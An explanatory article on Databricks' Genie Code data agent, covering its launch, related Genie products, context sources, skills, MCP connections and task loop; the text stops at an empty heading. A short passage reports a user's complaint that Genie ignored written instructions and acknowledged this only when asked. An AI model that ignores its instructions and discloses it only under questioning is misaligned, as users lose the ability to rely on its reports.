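# Genie Code, the Databricks agent for data work

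## What Genie Code is and how it came about

Genie Code is an AI agent for data work, made by the American software company Databricks for use inside its platform. Such an agent is a language model that plans steps, uses tools, reads the results and continues until the task is done. A user asks in ordinary language for, say, a table of weekly sales by region or a model that forecasts demand. Genie Code then looks for the relevant data, writes the code, runs it and corrects errors. Databricks launched it under this name on 11 March 2026, but customers had already been using much of it for months as part of an older assistant.

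### Data work and its upkeep

Large organisations collect data from many places, such as shop tills, websites, factory sensors and payroll systems. Data engineers bring it together and make it usable. Data scientists look for patterns in it and train models to predict things such as which customers are about to leave. Analysts answer managers' questions, mostly using SQL (the standard language for querying tables) and dashboards (pages of charts that refresh as the data changes). In a small company, one person may do all of this.

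Much of what the engineers build consists of data pipelines, which are chains of programs that take in raw data, clean and combine it, and write tables that people and other software use. For example, a retailer's finance director may want to see yesterday's revenue on a dashboard by eight in the morning. One program copies the sales records from every shop overnight. Another removes duplicates and converts currencies, a third matches the sales to the product list, and the last writes a table of revenue per product line, which the dashboard reads. Each step depends on the ones before it, and they all run unattended.

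If somebody renames a column in the till software, the pipeline may stop with an error. The worse outcome is that it runs to the end and writes a wrong figure, which the finance director is the first to notice. According to TechTarget's *Latest Databricks tools use AI to simplify AI development*, pipelines also sometimes break when an organisation puts more load on them than their builders planned for, and the engineers repairing them may be working on pipelines built with now-outdated tools by people who left years ago.

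This is why upkeep takes so much of the working week. In SiliconANGLE's *Databricks launches data engineering copilot and acquires agent evaluation startup Quotient AI* (2026), Ken Wong, a senior director of product management at Databricks, described "a huge part" of most data practitioners' work as operational: keeping pipelines running, troubleshooting, and coping with changes upstream. Briefly's launch-day story, *Databricks launches 'Genie Code' to own the next frontier of vibe-coding*, likewise describes data staff as spending more effort on maintaining and extending pipelines than on building new ones. Neither article includes a figure, and Wong's company sells a product meant to solve the problem, but the general point is uncontroversial among people who do this work.

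Powell, Oshri and Hutchins (2026), in *What's new in Genie Code at Data + AI Summit 2026*, call the model "the small part" of a machine learning project. They write that most of the time goes into turning raw data into features (the input variables a model learns from), running experiments, putting a candidate model into live use and maintaining it. Hanlin Tang, Databricks' chief technology officer for neural networks, told SiliconANGLE that the early stages include finding missing values, filling them in and transforming the table. Tang called this "grungy work" and said Genie Code now does much of it.

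### Databricks and the parts of its platform

Databricks, a San Francisco company, sells a cloud platform on which organisations store data, run pipelines and queries, train models and build AI applications. The platform runs on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In its press release for Genie Code, Databricks (2026) said that more than 20,000 organisations use the platform, including over 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

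Databricks grew quickly in 2026. When it closed a $5 billion funding round in August, it reported a revenue run-rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $7 billion, annual growth above 80% and a valuation of $190 billion (Databricks, 2026). In December 2025 it had reported a run-rate of $4.8 billion, growth above 55% and a valuation of $134 billion (Databricks, 2025). The company is still privately held, so outsiders can't check these figures against public accounts.

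Three parts of the platform matter for understanding Genie Code.

Unity Catalog is the register of a customer's data and AI assets. It holds metadata for each table: column names and types, descriptions, and who may read or change what. Genie Code uses it to find tables and is subject to its rules. According to Databricks' current documentation, *Genie Code*, the agent can access only the data and perform only the operations that its user has permission for.

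Unity Catalog also holds lineage, the record of which tables, jobs and dashboards depend on which others. In the retailer's case, lineage connects the revenue chart to the till records through every table in between, so an engineer can trace a suspicious figure to its origin or check which reports a change to a table would affect. Such records have long tended to cover only assets within the platform. Lineage that includes outside assets, such as a Salesforce source or a Tableau dashboard, became generally available on 8 June 2026, according to release notes from Microsoft (2026), which sells Databricks on its own cloud.

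Lakeflow, which Databricks introduced in June 2024, is its set of products for building and running pipelines. Databricks' *What is the best platform for agentic data engineering?* divides it into three parts: Lakeflow Connect brings in data from more than 100 kinds of source, Declarative Pipelines transforms it, and Lakeflow Jobs schedules and coordinates the work. "Declarative" means that the engineer describes the tables they want and the framework handles much of the rest, including processing only new data, recovering from errors and tracking data quality.

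MLflow, which dates from 2018 according to Sacra's *Databricks at $4B ARR growing 50% YoY*, keeps records of machine learning experiments. A data scientist may train the same model forty times with different settings. MLflow stores the settings, the resulting models and their measurements, so the team can later tell which version was best and how it was made.

### The launch of 11 March 2026

Making the case for Genie Code, Databricks' co-founder and chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said in the release that software development had moved over the previous six months from AI that assists with code to agents that do the engineering. He argued that data teams would now make the same shift, with agents doing the work and people guiding them, and called this "Agentic Data Work". According to Databricks, the older tools help write code but leave the planning, checking, operating and maintaining to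 people.

Databricks argues that data teams need more than the coding agents programmers use, because those agents work from source files, and much of what a data worker needs to know is not in them. Wong's example is annual recurring revenue. A company's working definition of it may be in a file, but is more likely to be found in the queries its staff have run. If that is right, an agent with access to the platform's records has an advantage that a better language model alone would not remove. Databricks owns the platform, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

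The release credits Genie Code with five abilities:

- **Machine learning.** It plans, writes and deploys models, logs the experiments in MLflow and tunes the serving endpoints, the addresses at which other software calls a finished model.
- **Data engineering.** It allows for the differences between staging (a rehearsal copy) and production (the live systems a business depends on). It sets up change data capture, which passes on changes in a source as they occur, and applies data quality rules.
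- **Maintenance.** It monitors Lakeflow pipelines and AI models in the background, sorts out failures, investigates anomalies and adjusts computing resources before a person steps in.
- **Company context.** Through Unity Catalog it works with the customer's business terms, access rules and audit requirements, including for data on outside platforms.
- **Improvement with use.** A persistent memory updates its instructions on the basis of past interactions and coding preferences.

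Databricks reported that Genie Code had a success rate of 77.1% in a test on data science tasks, compared with 32.1% for leading coding agents. It also announced that it had bought Quotient AI, a start-up that evaluates agents.

Customers could use Genie Code straight away, except for its background maintenance. heise's *Databricks presents Genie Code* lists it as available without elaborate configuration in notebooks (documents that mix code, results and notes), the SQL editor and the Lakeflow pipelines editor. Citing Databricks, heise also reported that the agents meant to monitor permanently in the background were not yet available and would follow soon. Databricks' press release, however, describes background monitoring in the present tense, as something Genie Code already does.

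### What was new and what Databricks renamed

The launch looks more modest in the company's technical notes. The 11 March entry in Databricks' *March 2026* (2026) is headed "Databricks Assistant is now Genie Code". It mentions expanded abilities for autonomous multi-step tasks and the move of Agent mode to general availability for data science, data engineering and dashboard authoring. General availability is the last release stage, after the Beta and Public Preview in which customers try out a feature that may still change.

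At first, Databricks Assistant generated SQL and Python, resolved errors and answered questions alongside the user's code. Two years after the Assistant launched, Wendell, Oshri and colleagues announced an agent inside it in *Introducing Databricks Assistant Data Science Agent*. Users reached the agent by switching the Assistant to Agent Mode. From a single prompt, it could search Unity Catalog for suitable tables, explore them, train and evaluate a forecasting model with MLflow, summarise the results and keep trying fixes until an error went away.

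It also had a planner for longer jobs. The agent proposed detailed steps, asked questions where the request was unclear, and revised the plan based on the answers. When the user clicked Continue, it worked through the steps and reviewed results with the user along the way. It asked for approval before running code, which the user could give once, for the rest of the conversation, or until further notice. Wendell and colleagues mentioned guardrails against accidents such as deleting a table, but still advised customers to carefully review generated code that touched production data.

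At first an administrator had to switch this agent on. According to Databricks' *December 2025* (2025), Agent mode became a Public Preview on 23 December 2025 and was on by default for most customers. Databricks then added two extensions that the launch coverage in March presented as features of Genie Code. Skills, which are written procedures that the agent loads when a task calls for them, arrived on 6 January, according to Databricks' *January 2026* (2026). Databricks' *February 2026* (2026) announced connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link an agent to outside tools and data, on 4 February. Around the same time, the Assistant gained a Beta feature that built dashboards from prompts, including their datasets, charts, layouts and filters, according to Microsoft's documentation (2026).

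Most of what a data scientist could do with Genie Code on 11 March was already possible the day before, under another name and with a preview label. This included training models, using Unity Catalog as context, and using skills and outside tools. Dashboard authoring went from Beta to general availability within weeks.

The origin of the data engineering features is less clear. Wendell and colleagues had said they were building towards them, but the release notes from December to February have no entry for them, though Databricks has also used the name Data Engineering Agent for an assistant that creates, edits and debugs pipelines. The features became generally available in March. Wendell and colleagues had also listed memory among their plans. The Assistant already followed instructions that users had written, and in March Databricks claimed that the agent would now update them automatically.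 Background maintenance has no forerunner in the release notes, and heise's report makes clear that it was not yet available in March.

The old Assistant's chat remained available for a few months after the renaming. On 29 June 2026, Databricks removed the switch between Chat and Agent, and Genie Code has since run only in Agent mode (Databricks, 2026). Users who want only an explanation have to say so in the prompt.

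### The Genie family

Databricks uses the name Genie for a group of products, and their names have changed often enough to confuse people who work with them. The original Genie let office workers ask questions about their company's data in a chat window. By autumn 2026 the group had four main products, which differ in who uses them and what they can change.

| Product | Users | What it can change | Earlier name |
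|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Agents | Business users, with data that analysts have selected for them | Nothing in the tables it queries; it can act in connected outside tools | Genie Spaces |
| Genie One | Business users in general | Documents and slides it creates; it can also act in connected tools | Databricks One |
| Genie Code | Engineers, data scientists and other technical staff | Code, tables, pipelines and dashboards, as far as the user's permissions go | Databricks Assistant |
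| Genie ZeroOps | Teams that run production systems | It proposes repairs, and people approve them | None |

A Genie Agent covers one subject. According to Databricks' *Genie Agents*, an analyst sets it up by choosing the datasets and supplying sample queries, definitions and instructions in the organisation's own vocabulary. Colleagues then ask it questions and get back a query, a table of results and charts. Technical staff can create one from Genie Code with a single prompt. Genie One is the general entry point for business users, with a simplified interface where they find dashboards and apps and ask questions without having to think about notebooks or computing resources.

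Databricks' *What is a data agent?* states that every query from the company's question-answering Genie is read-only, and Microsoft documents the same rule for Genie Spaces. An employee who asks a Genie Agent about last quarter's margins therefore cannot accidentally overwrite the margins table. Genie Code has no such general restriction, since a read-only agent would be of little use for building pipelines.

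"Read-only" applies to queries on tables, however, and the business products have gained other powers. Databricks' *Introducing Genie One, Genie Ontology and Genie Agents* advertised Genie Agents that write to external systems and complete workflows without oversight. According to Databricks' *AI/BI and Genie One release notes 2026* (2026), Genie Agents could take actions in tools such as Google Drive and Microsoft 365 only later, from 8 October, in Beta. Databricks' *Notes de version AI/BI et Genie One 2026* (2026) puts general availability at 20 November. On 9 October Genie One began to run code in an isolated sandbox, also in Beta, for analyses that go beyond SQL. Databricks says this code is limited by the user's existing permissions, as Genie Code is. By the end of 2026, the business products were closer to Genie Code than the labels suggest.

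Genie ZeroOps is a background agent for production systems. It monitors pipelines, jobs, tables and models, investigates problems and prepares fixes for a team to review. Genie App Builder makes business applications from descriptions, and Genie Migrate converts SQL from other vendors' data warehouses with the help of Genie Code. The agents draw on Genie Ontology, a map of a company's business terms and practices that is partly written by people and partly learned from use.

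### From March to November 2026

Databricks introduced most of this line-up on 16 June 2026, at its annual Data + AI Summit. Databricks (2026) presented Genie One as the main product and Genie Ontology as the layer of knowledge underneath it. Genie Code moved from a side panel to a full-page workspace, which Powell and colleagues call a command center. Users could now run several conversations in parallel and see which were still running and which were waiting for an answer. One customer, a consultant at Bosch, described running more than 15 conversations a day.

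At the June summit, Databricks also clarified how far Genie Code could work without the user, which the March launch had left vague. "Until now, Genie Code has been primarily interactive," wrote Powell and colleagues, meaning that the user asks, the agent responds and the user stays involved as the work goes on. Two additions were meant to change this. Scheduled tasks, which were "coming soon", would let Genie Code start work at a set time, for instance to check the results of overnight jobs, and leave them for the user to review. ZeroOps, a separate product, would monitor live systems in the background and take over most of the maintenance that Databricks had advertised in March as an ability of Genie Code. It was due to enter private preview, open only to selected customers, shortly after the summit.

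The changes that summer were mostly commercial. On 8 July, Databricks began charging for Genie Code based on usage, with a free monthly allowance for each user.

The next large announcement concerned office workers more than engineers. On 11 November 2026, Databricks (2026) launched a second generation of Genie, which it describes as "always-on". The agent works on long tasks by itself and brings decisions to people through a priority inbox and email. *Genie One* (Databricks, 2026), posted the same day, lists an autonomous agent among the parts of Genie One. *Databricks' new Genie tool is the latest sign of the AI industry's ...* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes an assistant that shadows an employee through the day, making suggestions and fetching information as events require. The launch came one day after Anthropic released its own office tools.

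Ghodsi told Oreskovic that the product had made him "a 10x better CEO", but the claim is hard to weigh because he sells the product. The uses he demonstrated to a reporter are more informative. According to Сизов's Ukrainian-language account, *ШІ агент Databricks розповідає генеральному директору Алі Годсі неприховану правду* (2026), they included an analysis of the weak spots in a staff survey and a summary of a sales pitch that had gone badly, including the features the prospective customer had found missing. Ghodsi reasoned that in a company of 12,000 people, nobody volunteers such news to the chief executive. These uses don't involve pipeline work, for which Databricks' documentation still directs technical staff to Genie Code.

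## How it finds the right data and learns a team's conventions

A programmer who wants a coding agent to repair a function can usually give it most of what it needs, because the function, the code that calls it and the tests are all in one repository. A request for last month's revenue by region is harder because the agent has to choose a table, and the files may not show which of several similar tables the finance department trusts, whether "revenue" includes refunds, or whose dashboard will fail if a column changes. Databricks based its case for Genie Code on this difference. According to heise, the company lists metadata, lineage, usage patterns and governance policies as the context that conventional coding agents lack.

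Powell and colleagues apply the same argument to machine learning. A generic agent has not seen a team's past experiments, its evaluation sets or how the team weighs one objective against another, so the agent guesses. A wrong guess is easy to miss because a query on the wrong table still returns a plausible number.

Even after finding the right table, an agent may not know how to interpret a question. Alase and Tomlinson's guide on Databricks' blog, *Operationalizing Genie Ontology in Your Data Stack*, describes a hypothetical company where "customer" means an active account in the sales department but any account, past or present, in the support department. Both counts are correct by their own definitions, and an agent can't tell from the SQL which one a manager means.

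### Choosing between three sales tables

Suppose a retailer has three tables with similar names, and an analyst asks for last month's revenue by region.

| Table | Description in Unity Catalog | Queries last month | Source | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sales_final` | None | 2 | An old spreadsheet | Nothing |
| `sales_all` | Every till transaction, before refunds | 900 | The tills | A stock program and `sales_net_daily` |
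| `sales_net_daily` | Sales after refunds, in euros, per shop and day | 140 | `sales_all` | The finance dashboard |

The right table for the analyst's question is `sales_net_daily`. Lineage shows that the finance dashboard reads it, and its description confirms that it leaves out refunds. Names alone would favour `sales_final`, a leftover table that nobody maintains. Popularity rules that table out but favours `sales_all`, which the stock program queries about thirty times a day. `sales_all` would have been the right table if the analyst had asked how many transactions went through the tills.

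Genie Code identifies relevant datasets by popularity, lineage, code samples and Unity Catalog metadata, according to Oshri, Steenstra and colleagues in *Agentic Data Engineering with Genie Code and Lakeflow*. Code samples show how people use a table. For example, if every existing query on `sales_net_daily` excludes shop 999, the agent has a hint that shop 999 is a test entry. Oshri and colleagues don't explain how Genie Code weights the signals, so it is unclear what happens when they conflict, as popularity and lineage do here.

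Genie Code also uses the analyst's own activity. Databricks' *Tips to improve Genie Code responses* lists the context that the agent uses automatically: the code in the current notebook cell or editor tab, table and column names and descriptions, earlier prompts in the conversation, and the user's favourite and active tables. Recent work in `sales_all` on a different question may therefore make the agent more likely to choose that table. The simplest way to avoid this is to name the right table in the prompt with an @ sign. Users who don't know which table is right can search with the command `/findTables`.

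Each signal can mislead. Heavy use may come from a single program that queries the table often, or from a mistake that has spread through a department. Lineage records show that the finance dashboard reads a table, but the dashboard may be reading the wrong one. The records also omit manual exports, such as a colleague copying the table into a spreadsheet every Monday, so a change that looks harmless in them can still break something.

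### Descriptions, keys and metric definitions

Adding descriptions is the easiest way to improve the agent's choices. Alase and Tomlinson give the example of a table called `fct_rev_daily` with a column called `rev_amt`. An agent can only guess what these names mean until someone explains that the table holds daily recognised revenue, net of refunds, by product, and that the column is in US dollars. A comment can also explain the format of the values. If a column stores a person's height as text in feet and inches, Databricks suggests including a sample such as "6-2", which might otherwise look like a subtraction or a date.

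Large companies have too many tables to describe by hand, so Databricks offers dbxmetagen, a tool that uses language models to draft the descriptions. A person approves them before they go into Unity Catalog. A reviewer who approves hundreds in one sitting will probably miss some errors, and a confidently worded but wrong description may be worse for the agent than a missing one.

Agents also guess how tables fit together. Engineers can show them how to join tables by declaring keys in Unity Catalog. For instance, a key can specify that the shop number in the sales table refers to the shop number in the table of shops. Alase and Tomlinson call declaring keys one of the most direct ways to reduce join errors, but Unity Catalog doesn't enforce the keys, so the agent will keep joining the tables as declared even if the data stops matching. Metadata can't repair bad data either. A customer with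 three different IDs in three systems may be counted as three customers, even if the tables are well documented.

For its most important figures, a team can write a metric view, a Unity Catalog object that defines a calculation once for everyone. The view stores the formula and applies it at query time to whatever grouping the user asks for. For example, suppose a company wants its average order value, and one region has 10 orders worth €1,000 in total while another has 90 orders worth €1,800. The regional averages are €100 and €20. An agent that finds a table of these averages and averages them again gets €60, but the correct figure is €2,800 divided by 100 orders, or €28. With a metric view, the agent doesn't have to work out the aggregation itself. The view can also list synonyms, so that a question about "sales" leads to the right measure.

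Teams use Pages to define terms that aren't calculations. According to Databricks' *Pages*, a Page is a governed definition of a business concept, such as an entity or an acronym, and Genie One uses it over anything the system has inferred. Teams can also certify assets they trust and mark old ones as deprecated, which helps both people and agents choose which assets to use.

Genie Code can help with this groundwork. It drafts metric views from plain-language descriptions, imports definitions from the rival dashboard products Tableau and Power BI, and extracts proposed Pages from company documents, flagging duplicates and conflicts. The agent therefore drafts some of the definitions that later guide it, so human review before publication is more important than it looks. Definitions can also become outdated. If the finance department decides in April to exclude gift cards from revenue and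 nobody edits the metric view, the old formula remains the company's official one, and the agent will use it over newer queries that correctly exclude gift cards.

### Genie Ontology

Few companies will ever write down all their definitions, and Genie Ontology is Databricks' attempt to infer the rest. Alase and Tomlinson advise teams to model the "head", meaning the few definitions that must be right, and to let the system infer the "tail". Genie Ontology was not part of the March launch, and it was still a preview at the June summit, according to Atlan's *What is Genie Ontology?*. On 9 November, Databricks' *Genie Code features and capabilities* labelled its use in Genie Code a Public Preview. Databricks had dropped the label by 3 December.

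The inferred part consists of snippets, which are short statements that Genie extracts automatically from metric views, dashboards, SQL queries and Genie Agents. Databricks' *Genie Ontology* gives three examples. One defines an active user as a distinct user, counted once across all platforms. Another directs revenue questions to a particular Genie Agent, and the third states that a lead counts as qualified only after the customer has booked a demo. The SQL queries can also come from outside tools, as long as they run on Databricks and so appear in its query history.

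Each snippet gets an authority score based on where it came from, how often people use it and how fresh it is. When a user asks a question, Genie ranks the relevant snippets, leaves out those the user doesn't have permission to see and tries to resolve contradictions. Metric views, Pages, certified assets and curated Genie Agents generally take precedence over inferred snippets on the same topic. If the conflict remains, Genie may ask the user. Genie Code mainly receives metric definitions and hints for joining tables, which it uses when writing SQL. Powell and colleagues write that the ontology also learns how a team builds features and evaluates models, so the agent follows those patterns instead of generic defaults.

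DataHub's *What Is Databricks Genie One* compares the scoring to PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. A definition scores higher when it is tied to certified and widely used assets. DataHub, which sells a competing product, acknowledges that customers get useful context without first doing a modelling project, but argues that inferred context "is only as sound as the habits it learns from".

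That criticism seems right, and Databricks concedes much of it by ranking human definitions above inferred ones. Where nobody has written a definition, a mistake that analysts have copied into forty queries can outrank the correct version in one new query. Genie Code could also reinforce its own mistakes. If it uses the wrong table, its queries may enter the history from which Genie extracts snippets, making that table look more popular. Databricks doesn't mention giving less weight to queries written by agents.

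In *Genie Ontology*, a post on Databricks' community forum, ali_lmalki asked whether automatic curation has meaningful drawbacks and whether customers can inspect or export the result. They can inspect it to some extent. A Genie One answer links to the snippets behind it, and each snippet shows its source, author and lineage. Nobody can edit a snippet directly, so to correct one, a team has to change the asset it came from or write an official definition that overrides it.

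Users can see a snippet only if they have access to its source. A user who can't open a particular Genie Agent, for example, can't see the snippets that came from it. Alase and Tomlinson write that the search also leaves these snippets out, so they can't influence an answer indirectly. As a result, two colleagues can ask the same question and get different answers, with no obvious sign of the reason. The exception is business definitions that administrators add from tools such as Power BI, a feature still in Beta. Everyone in the customer's account can use the resulting snippets, so a company that keeps, say, its formula for choosing which shops to close in Power BI should consider this before connecting it.

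Databricks also recommends restricting access to old or experimental assets to keep them out of answers. This works, but people who may still need those assets lose access too. Genie Agents include a benchmark feature for checking results, but customers must supply their own test questions, correct answers and reviewers to check Genie One or the ontology as a whole. In June, Ghodsi told the summit, "I'm not going to say we've completely solved context," according to TechTarget.

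### Instructions, skills and memory

Teams can tell Genie Code in writing which chart library they prefer, how they name tables and which checks they run before a release. Much of what a new colleague learns in the first month is conventions like these rather than definitions.

Written instructions are the simplest way to teach Genie Code a team's conventions. Users write them in a text file in their own workspace folder, and an administrator can write a second file for everyone. *Customizing Databricks Assistant with Instructions* (Oshri, Chan and colleagues), written before the product was renamed Genie Code, suggests using them for code conventions, business terms and canonical tables, such as `gold_sales` for sales figures. According to Databricks' *Customize Genie Code with custom instructions*, they apply to every response except those from Quick Fix and Autocomplete. If the two files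 conflict, the administrator's generally takes priority.

Genie Code receives its instructions with every task, even when they are irrelevant. *Personalizing Genie Code with instructions, skills, memory, and MCP*, by Banchik, Oshri and colleagues, gives the example of a rule for formatting SQL, which the agent receives even while it is debugging Python. Genie Code also ignores everything after the first 20,000 characters of an instruction file, so a rule added at the end of a long file may have no effect. The agent doesn't look things up just because an instruction refers to them, so "Follow the revenue guide" is of little use unless the file contains the relevant part of the guide.

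Genie Code also reads files named `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, which teams often already keep for other coding agents. When a user opens a notebook, Genie Code searches the folders above it for these files and adds their contents to its context. This saves work, but a file copied in with a project takes effect without anyone enabling it.

Writing a rule down does not guarantee that Genie Code will follow it. In *Improving Genie Space via text instructions*, michael365 complained that Genie very often ignored the instructions and acknowledged them only when asked why. This was one user's experience with the question-answering product, but Genie Code's instructions are also text that a language model has to interpret.

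Skills suit longer procedures that matter only for certain tasks. Each skill has its own folder with a `SKILL.md` file, which gives a name and description, followed by the steps, examples and exceptions. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run. Genie Code loads a skill when its description matches the request or when the user names it, so a team's routine for checking a new pipeline doesn't take up room in a conversation about chart colours. Databricks supplies built-in skills for common work such as dashboards and pipelines. Users can add their own, and since 6 April 2026 administrators have been able to share skills across a workspace, according to *Databricks Workspace Skills for Genie Code*.

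If a skill's description is vague, the skill may stay unused when the team needs it or load when it shouldn't. Databricks' *Extend Genie Code with agent skills* recommends workspace skills for enforcing organisation-wide standards, such as masking sensitive columns. But a skill can't guarantee masking because it may fail to load, so a column mask in Unity Catalog is more reliable, since it applies to every query.

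If an administrator uploads a workspace skill under a name already in use, it replaces the old one for everybody. Edits don't reach conversations already under way, so an engineer who corrects a procedure may still see the old version in an open chat. Databricks advises keeping skills under version control, which lets a team restore an earlier copy. Users can also ask Genie Code to turn completed work into a skill. This is quick, but any shortcut or mistake in the original work may become part of the procedure.

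On 27 October 2026 Databricks announced a ready-made library of skills for healthcare and life sciences. According to Databricks' *Vital Skills* (2026), the company's industry experts built it for analytical and scientific development with Genie Code. The announcement also explains how Databricks developed the skills and evaluated them itself. Such a library can cover what organisations in a field have in common, but a hospital's own staff still have to write down details specific to it, such as which table leaves out its test patients.

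Memory is meant to spare users from writing some of these instructions themselves. Databricks' documentation describes it more modestly than the launch announcement did. Users can ask Genie Code to remember something, and the agent saves it separately from the instructions file and recalls it in later sessions when it seems relevant. The most likely problem is that saved notes will become outdated. A note that sales data is in `gold_sales` is useful until the team replaces that table, and by then the user may have forgotten the note.

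It is hard to tell how many teams use these features. Norberg, a data engineer who had used the assistant for a couple of years, admitted spending little time on custom instructions, skills or MCP connections before deciding to try them properly.

### Connections to outside tools

Some of the missing facts are in other systems, such as a repair guide in Confluence, a ticket in Jira or a discussion in Slack. MCP lets Genie Code search these systems when it needs to, so users don't have to copy the text into a prompt. Databricks' *Connect Genie Code to MCP servers* lists ready-made connectors for those three products and for Google Drive, Gmail, Microsoft 365 and GitHub, among others. Administrators decide which servers are available, and each user signs in separately. The documents stay in their original systems, and the model receives only the results of each search or other tool call.

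Genie Code's connections to outside sources can fail in ways that are easy to miss. It doesn't always use a connected source, so Databricks suggests telling it to in the prompt. It also gives no warning when a sign-in expires. The Google Drive and Microsoft 365 connectors can't read PDFs, so if a company's policy on customer addresses is in a PDF, Genie Code may tell an engineer that there is no policy. By default, the GitHub connector can access only public repositories, which excludes most company code until an administrator changes the setup. A search can also return an outdated guide.

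Genie Code may also limit the number of tools it can use. In May 2026, DataHub's setup guide gave a cap of 20 across all connected servers, but Databricks' later documentation doesn't list one.

### Whether a general coding agent can get the same context

MCP works in both directions, so a company could connect Claude Code or another general agent to Unity Catalog and the ontology. If Genie Code's advantage is its access to those records, the company could then do without it.

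Databricks' *Connect MCPs to AI assistants and coding agents* explains how to link Claude to the company's MCP servers, and Databricks names Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as coding agents that can use them. In May, before the ontology was a product, Microsoft listed ready-made servers for running SQL, searching documents, calling Unity Catalog functions and asking a Genie Space questions. Outside agents can now reach the ontology too, under the same Unity Catalog permissions. Databricks also publishes skills for its rivals' tools, and its *Agent skills for AI coding assistants* explains how to install them for assistants such as Claude and GitHub Copilot.

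General agents therefore lack the context only when nobody has connected them to Databricks. Genie Code starts with the user's open notebook, active tables and, after a failure, the error trace, whereas a connected outside agent has to request what it needs. To do that, it must first recognise that something is missing. If it sees no reason to question a table called `sales_final`, it may never request more information about it.

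Outside agents also have to connect through separate servers. Databricks recommends the Genie One server, which draws on the ontology, for business questions in ordinary language, and the SQL server for development and data engineering. An agent building a revenue table may therefore have to look up the definition of "revenue" through the Genie One server and then build the table through the SQL server. It may also not have access to the memories a user has built up in Genie Code, since Databricks doesn't describe the servers as passing them on. Skills and `AGENTS.md` files are easier to reuse because other agents use the same formats.

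A general agent has advantages too, such as working across a company's other software, which Genie Code isn't meant to do. Databricks states that Genie Code is not intended as a general-purpose programming assistant. Only tests of both kinds of agent on the same tasks, with the same connections, can show how much the closer integration helps. The argument about missing context is a stronger reason to write good descriptions and definitions than to choose a particular agent, because they improve every tool that uses them, as Alase and Tomlinson say of descriptions.

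## How it plans and runs a task

Genie Code works in a loop, using the result of each step to choose the next, until it has an answer or needs something from the user.

### From prompt to answer

An analyst at a language-learning company might open an empty notebook, tag the sign-ups table as `@signups`, and ask why sign-ups fell last week. Databricks' *Use Genie Code for data science* describes how the agent handles such requests.

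Genie Code starts with the table's metadata in Unity Catalog, such as its column names and descriptions. For a complex task, it may then write a plan and ask questions. Here it might propose to count sign-ups per week, split them by platform and country, and look more closely at whichever group had a drop in sign-ups. It asks whether people count as signed up when they create an account or only after they confirm their email address. The analyst chooses account creation.

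The agent then adds a cell to the notebook and runs it. By default, an AI classifier approves this step, but users can choose to approve each step themselves.

```sql
SELECT date_trunc('WEEK', created_at) AS week, count(*) AS signups
FROM signups
GROUP BY week
```

For example, a query might fail because it treats `created_at` as a timestamp, as the name suggests, when the column holds text such as "14/09/2026". The database can't convert that text unless the query specifies the format. Genie Code reads the error message, checks a few rows and finds that the day comes first. It then replaces `created_at` with `to_date(created_at, 'dd/MM/yyyy')` and runs the cell again.

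This time the query works, and it shows a fall from 5,000 sign-ups to 4,000. The next query splits them by platform.

| Platform | Week of 7 September | Week of 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 2,000 | 1,980 |
| iPhone | 1,500 | 1,510 |
| Android | 1,500 | 510 |

Genie Code now drops the country split from its plan and counts Android sign-ups by day. There were about 210 a day up to Tuesday and 17 a day from Wednesday, when version 8.2 of the Android app first appears in the table. The agent reports these figures and suggests testing the sign-up form in the new version.

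The analyst now knows where to look, but not the cause. The sign-up form may be broken, or people may be signing up as before while the new version fails to record it. The table would look the same in both cases, so someone has to try the app.

The date problem was easy to fix because it stopped the query. If the analyst had asked about the current week on a Thursday, the agent might have compared four days with a full week. That query would have run without an error and shown a drop that hadn't happened. Databricks warns that its AI features can misunderstand what a user wants, and advises reviewing and testing generated code before running it. This is hard to do in the default mode, where the agent usually runs the code without waiting.

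Genie Code sometimes pauses for the user to choose Continue or Reject. Choosing Reject tells it to try something else. The user can also halt it at any time with the Stop button.

The sign-ups task takes five or six tool calls. Databricks' *Why A Frontier Data Agent Outperforms General Coding Agents* reports an average of 8.3 calls per task over 401 tasks from the company's own use of Genie Code. Databricks says the number is low because the agent searches the catalog and remembers which tables people rely on, so it doesn't have to explore table by table.

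For small errors, users can get help without the whole loop. Quick Fix suggests single-line corrections, and a Diagnose Error button asks Genie Code to propose a repair for a failed cell. Users can also call Genie Code from inside a cell, but this version has not worked as well as the one in the side panel. A Databricks employee, replying to a complaint from lennonantonyy on the company's forum, acknowledged reports of slow notebooks and typing lag and recommended the "more capable" side-panel agent.

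### Tools and computing resources

Genie Code's tools depend on which part of Databricks the user is working in.

| Place | What Genie Code can do there |
|---|---|
| Notebook | Search for tables, add and edit cells, run them and read their output |
| SQL editor | Search for tables, write and run queries, and read the results |
| Lakeflow Pipelines Editor | Edit several source files at once, run one file or the whole pipeline, and inspect the tables it produces |
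| Dashboard | Create datasets, charts, filters and pages, and arrange the layout |
| MLflow | Read experiments, evaluations, prompts and records of what an AI application did |

The same question can therefore lead to different work. In the pipeline editor, Genie Code could follow the sign-up records from table to table and check whether one step was losing the Android rows. Databricks' *Use Genie Code for pipeline development* lists unexpected changes in row counts among the things Genie Code can point out. Genie Code can also do a dry run, which checks a pipeline without updating its tables, or a full refresh, which recomputes them from the beginning. On a dashboard, it would probably make a chart of sign-ups by platform with a date filter. Databricks' *Use Genie Code for dashboard authoring* describes it building both charts and the datasets behind them.

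Genie Code has narrower access in MLflow, where it reads traces (step-by-step logs of an AI application's work) but not the application's source code, according to Databricks' *Genie Code for agent observability and evaluation*. If a customer-service bot gives an empty answer, Genie Code may find that the document search returned nothing, but it can't identify the line of code responsible. Since June it has also been able to inspect the health of serving endpoints, according to Powell and colleagues.

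The generated code runs on the customer's Databricks computing resources. Databricks' *Get coding help from Genie Code* explains that the agent uses the computing resource already attached to the open notebook or SQL editor. Elsewhere it uses serverless compute, which is machines that Databricks starts and manages on demand. Customers without access to serverless compute need another resource available. Because the agent shares the notebook's computing resource, a heavy query from it may slow down the analyst's own cells.

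Genie Code uses AI Runtime, a Databricks service, to train models on graphics processors (GPUs). Powell and colleagues wrote in the announcement that Genie Code "moves to AI Runtime" when a job needs a GPU. But in Databricks' *Use Genie Code with AI Runtime*, the user connects the notebook to AI Runtime before giving Genie Code the task, so the move may be less automatic than the announcement suggested.

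### Parallel chats and the effort setting

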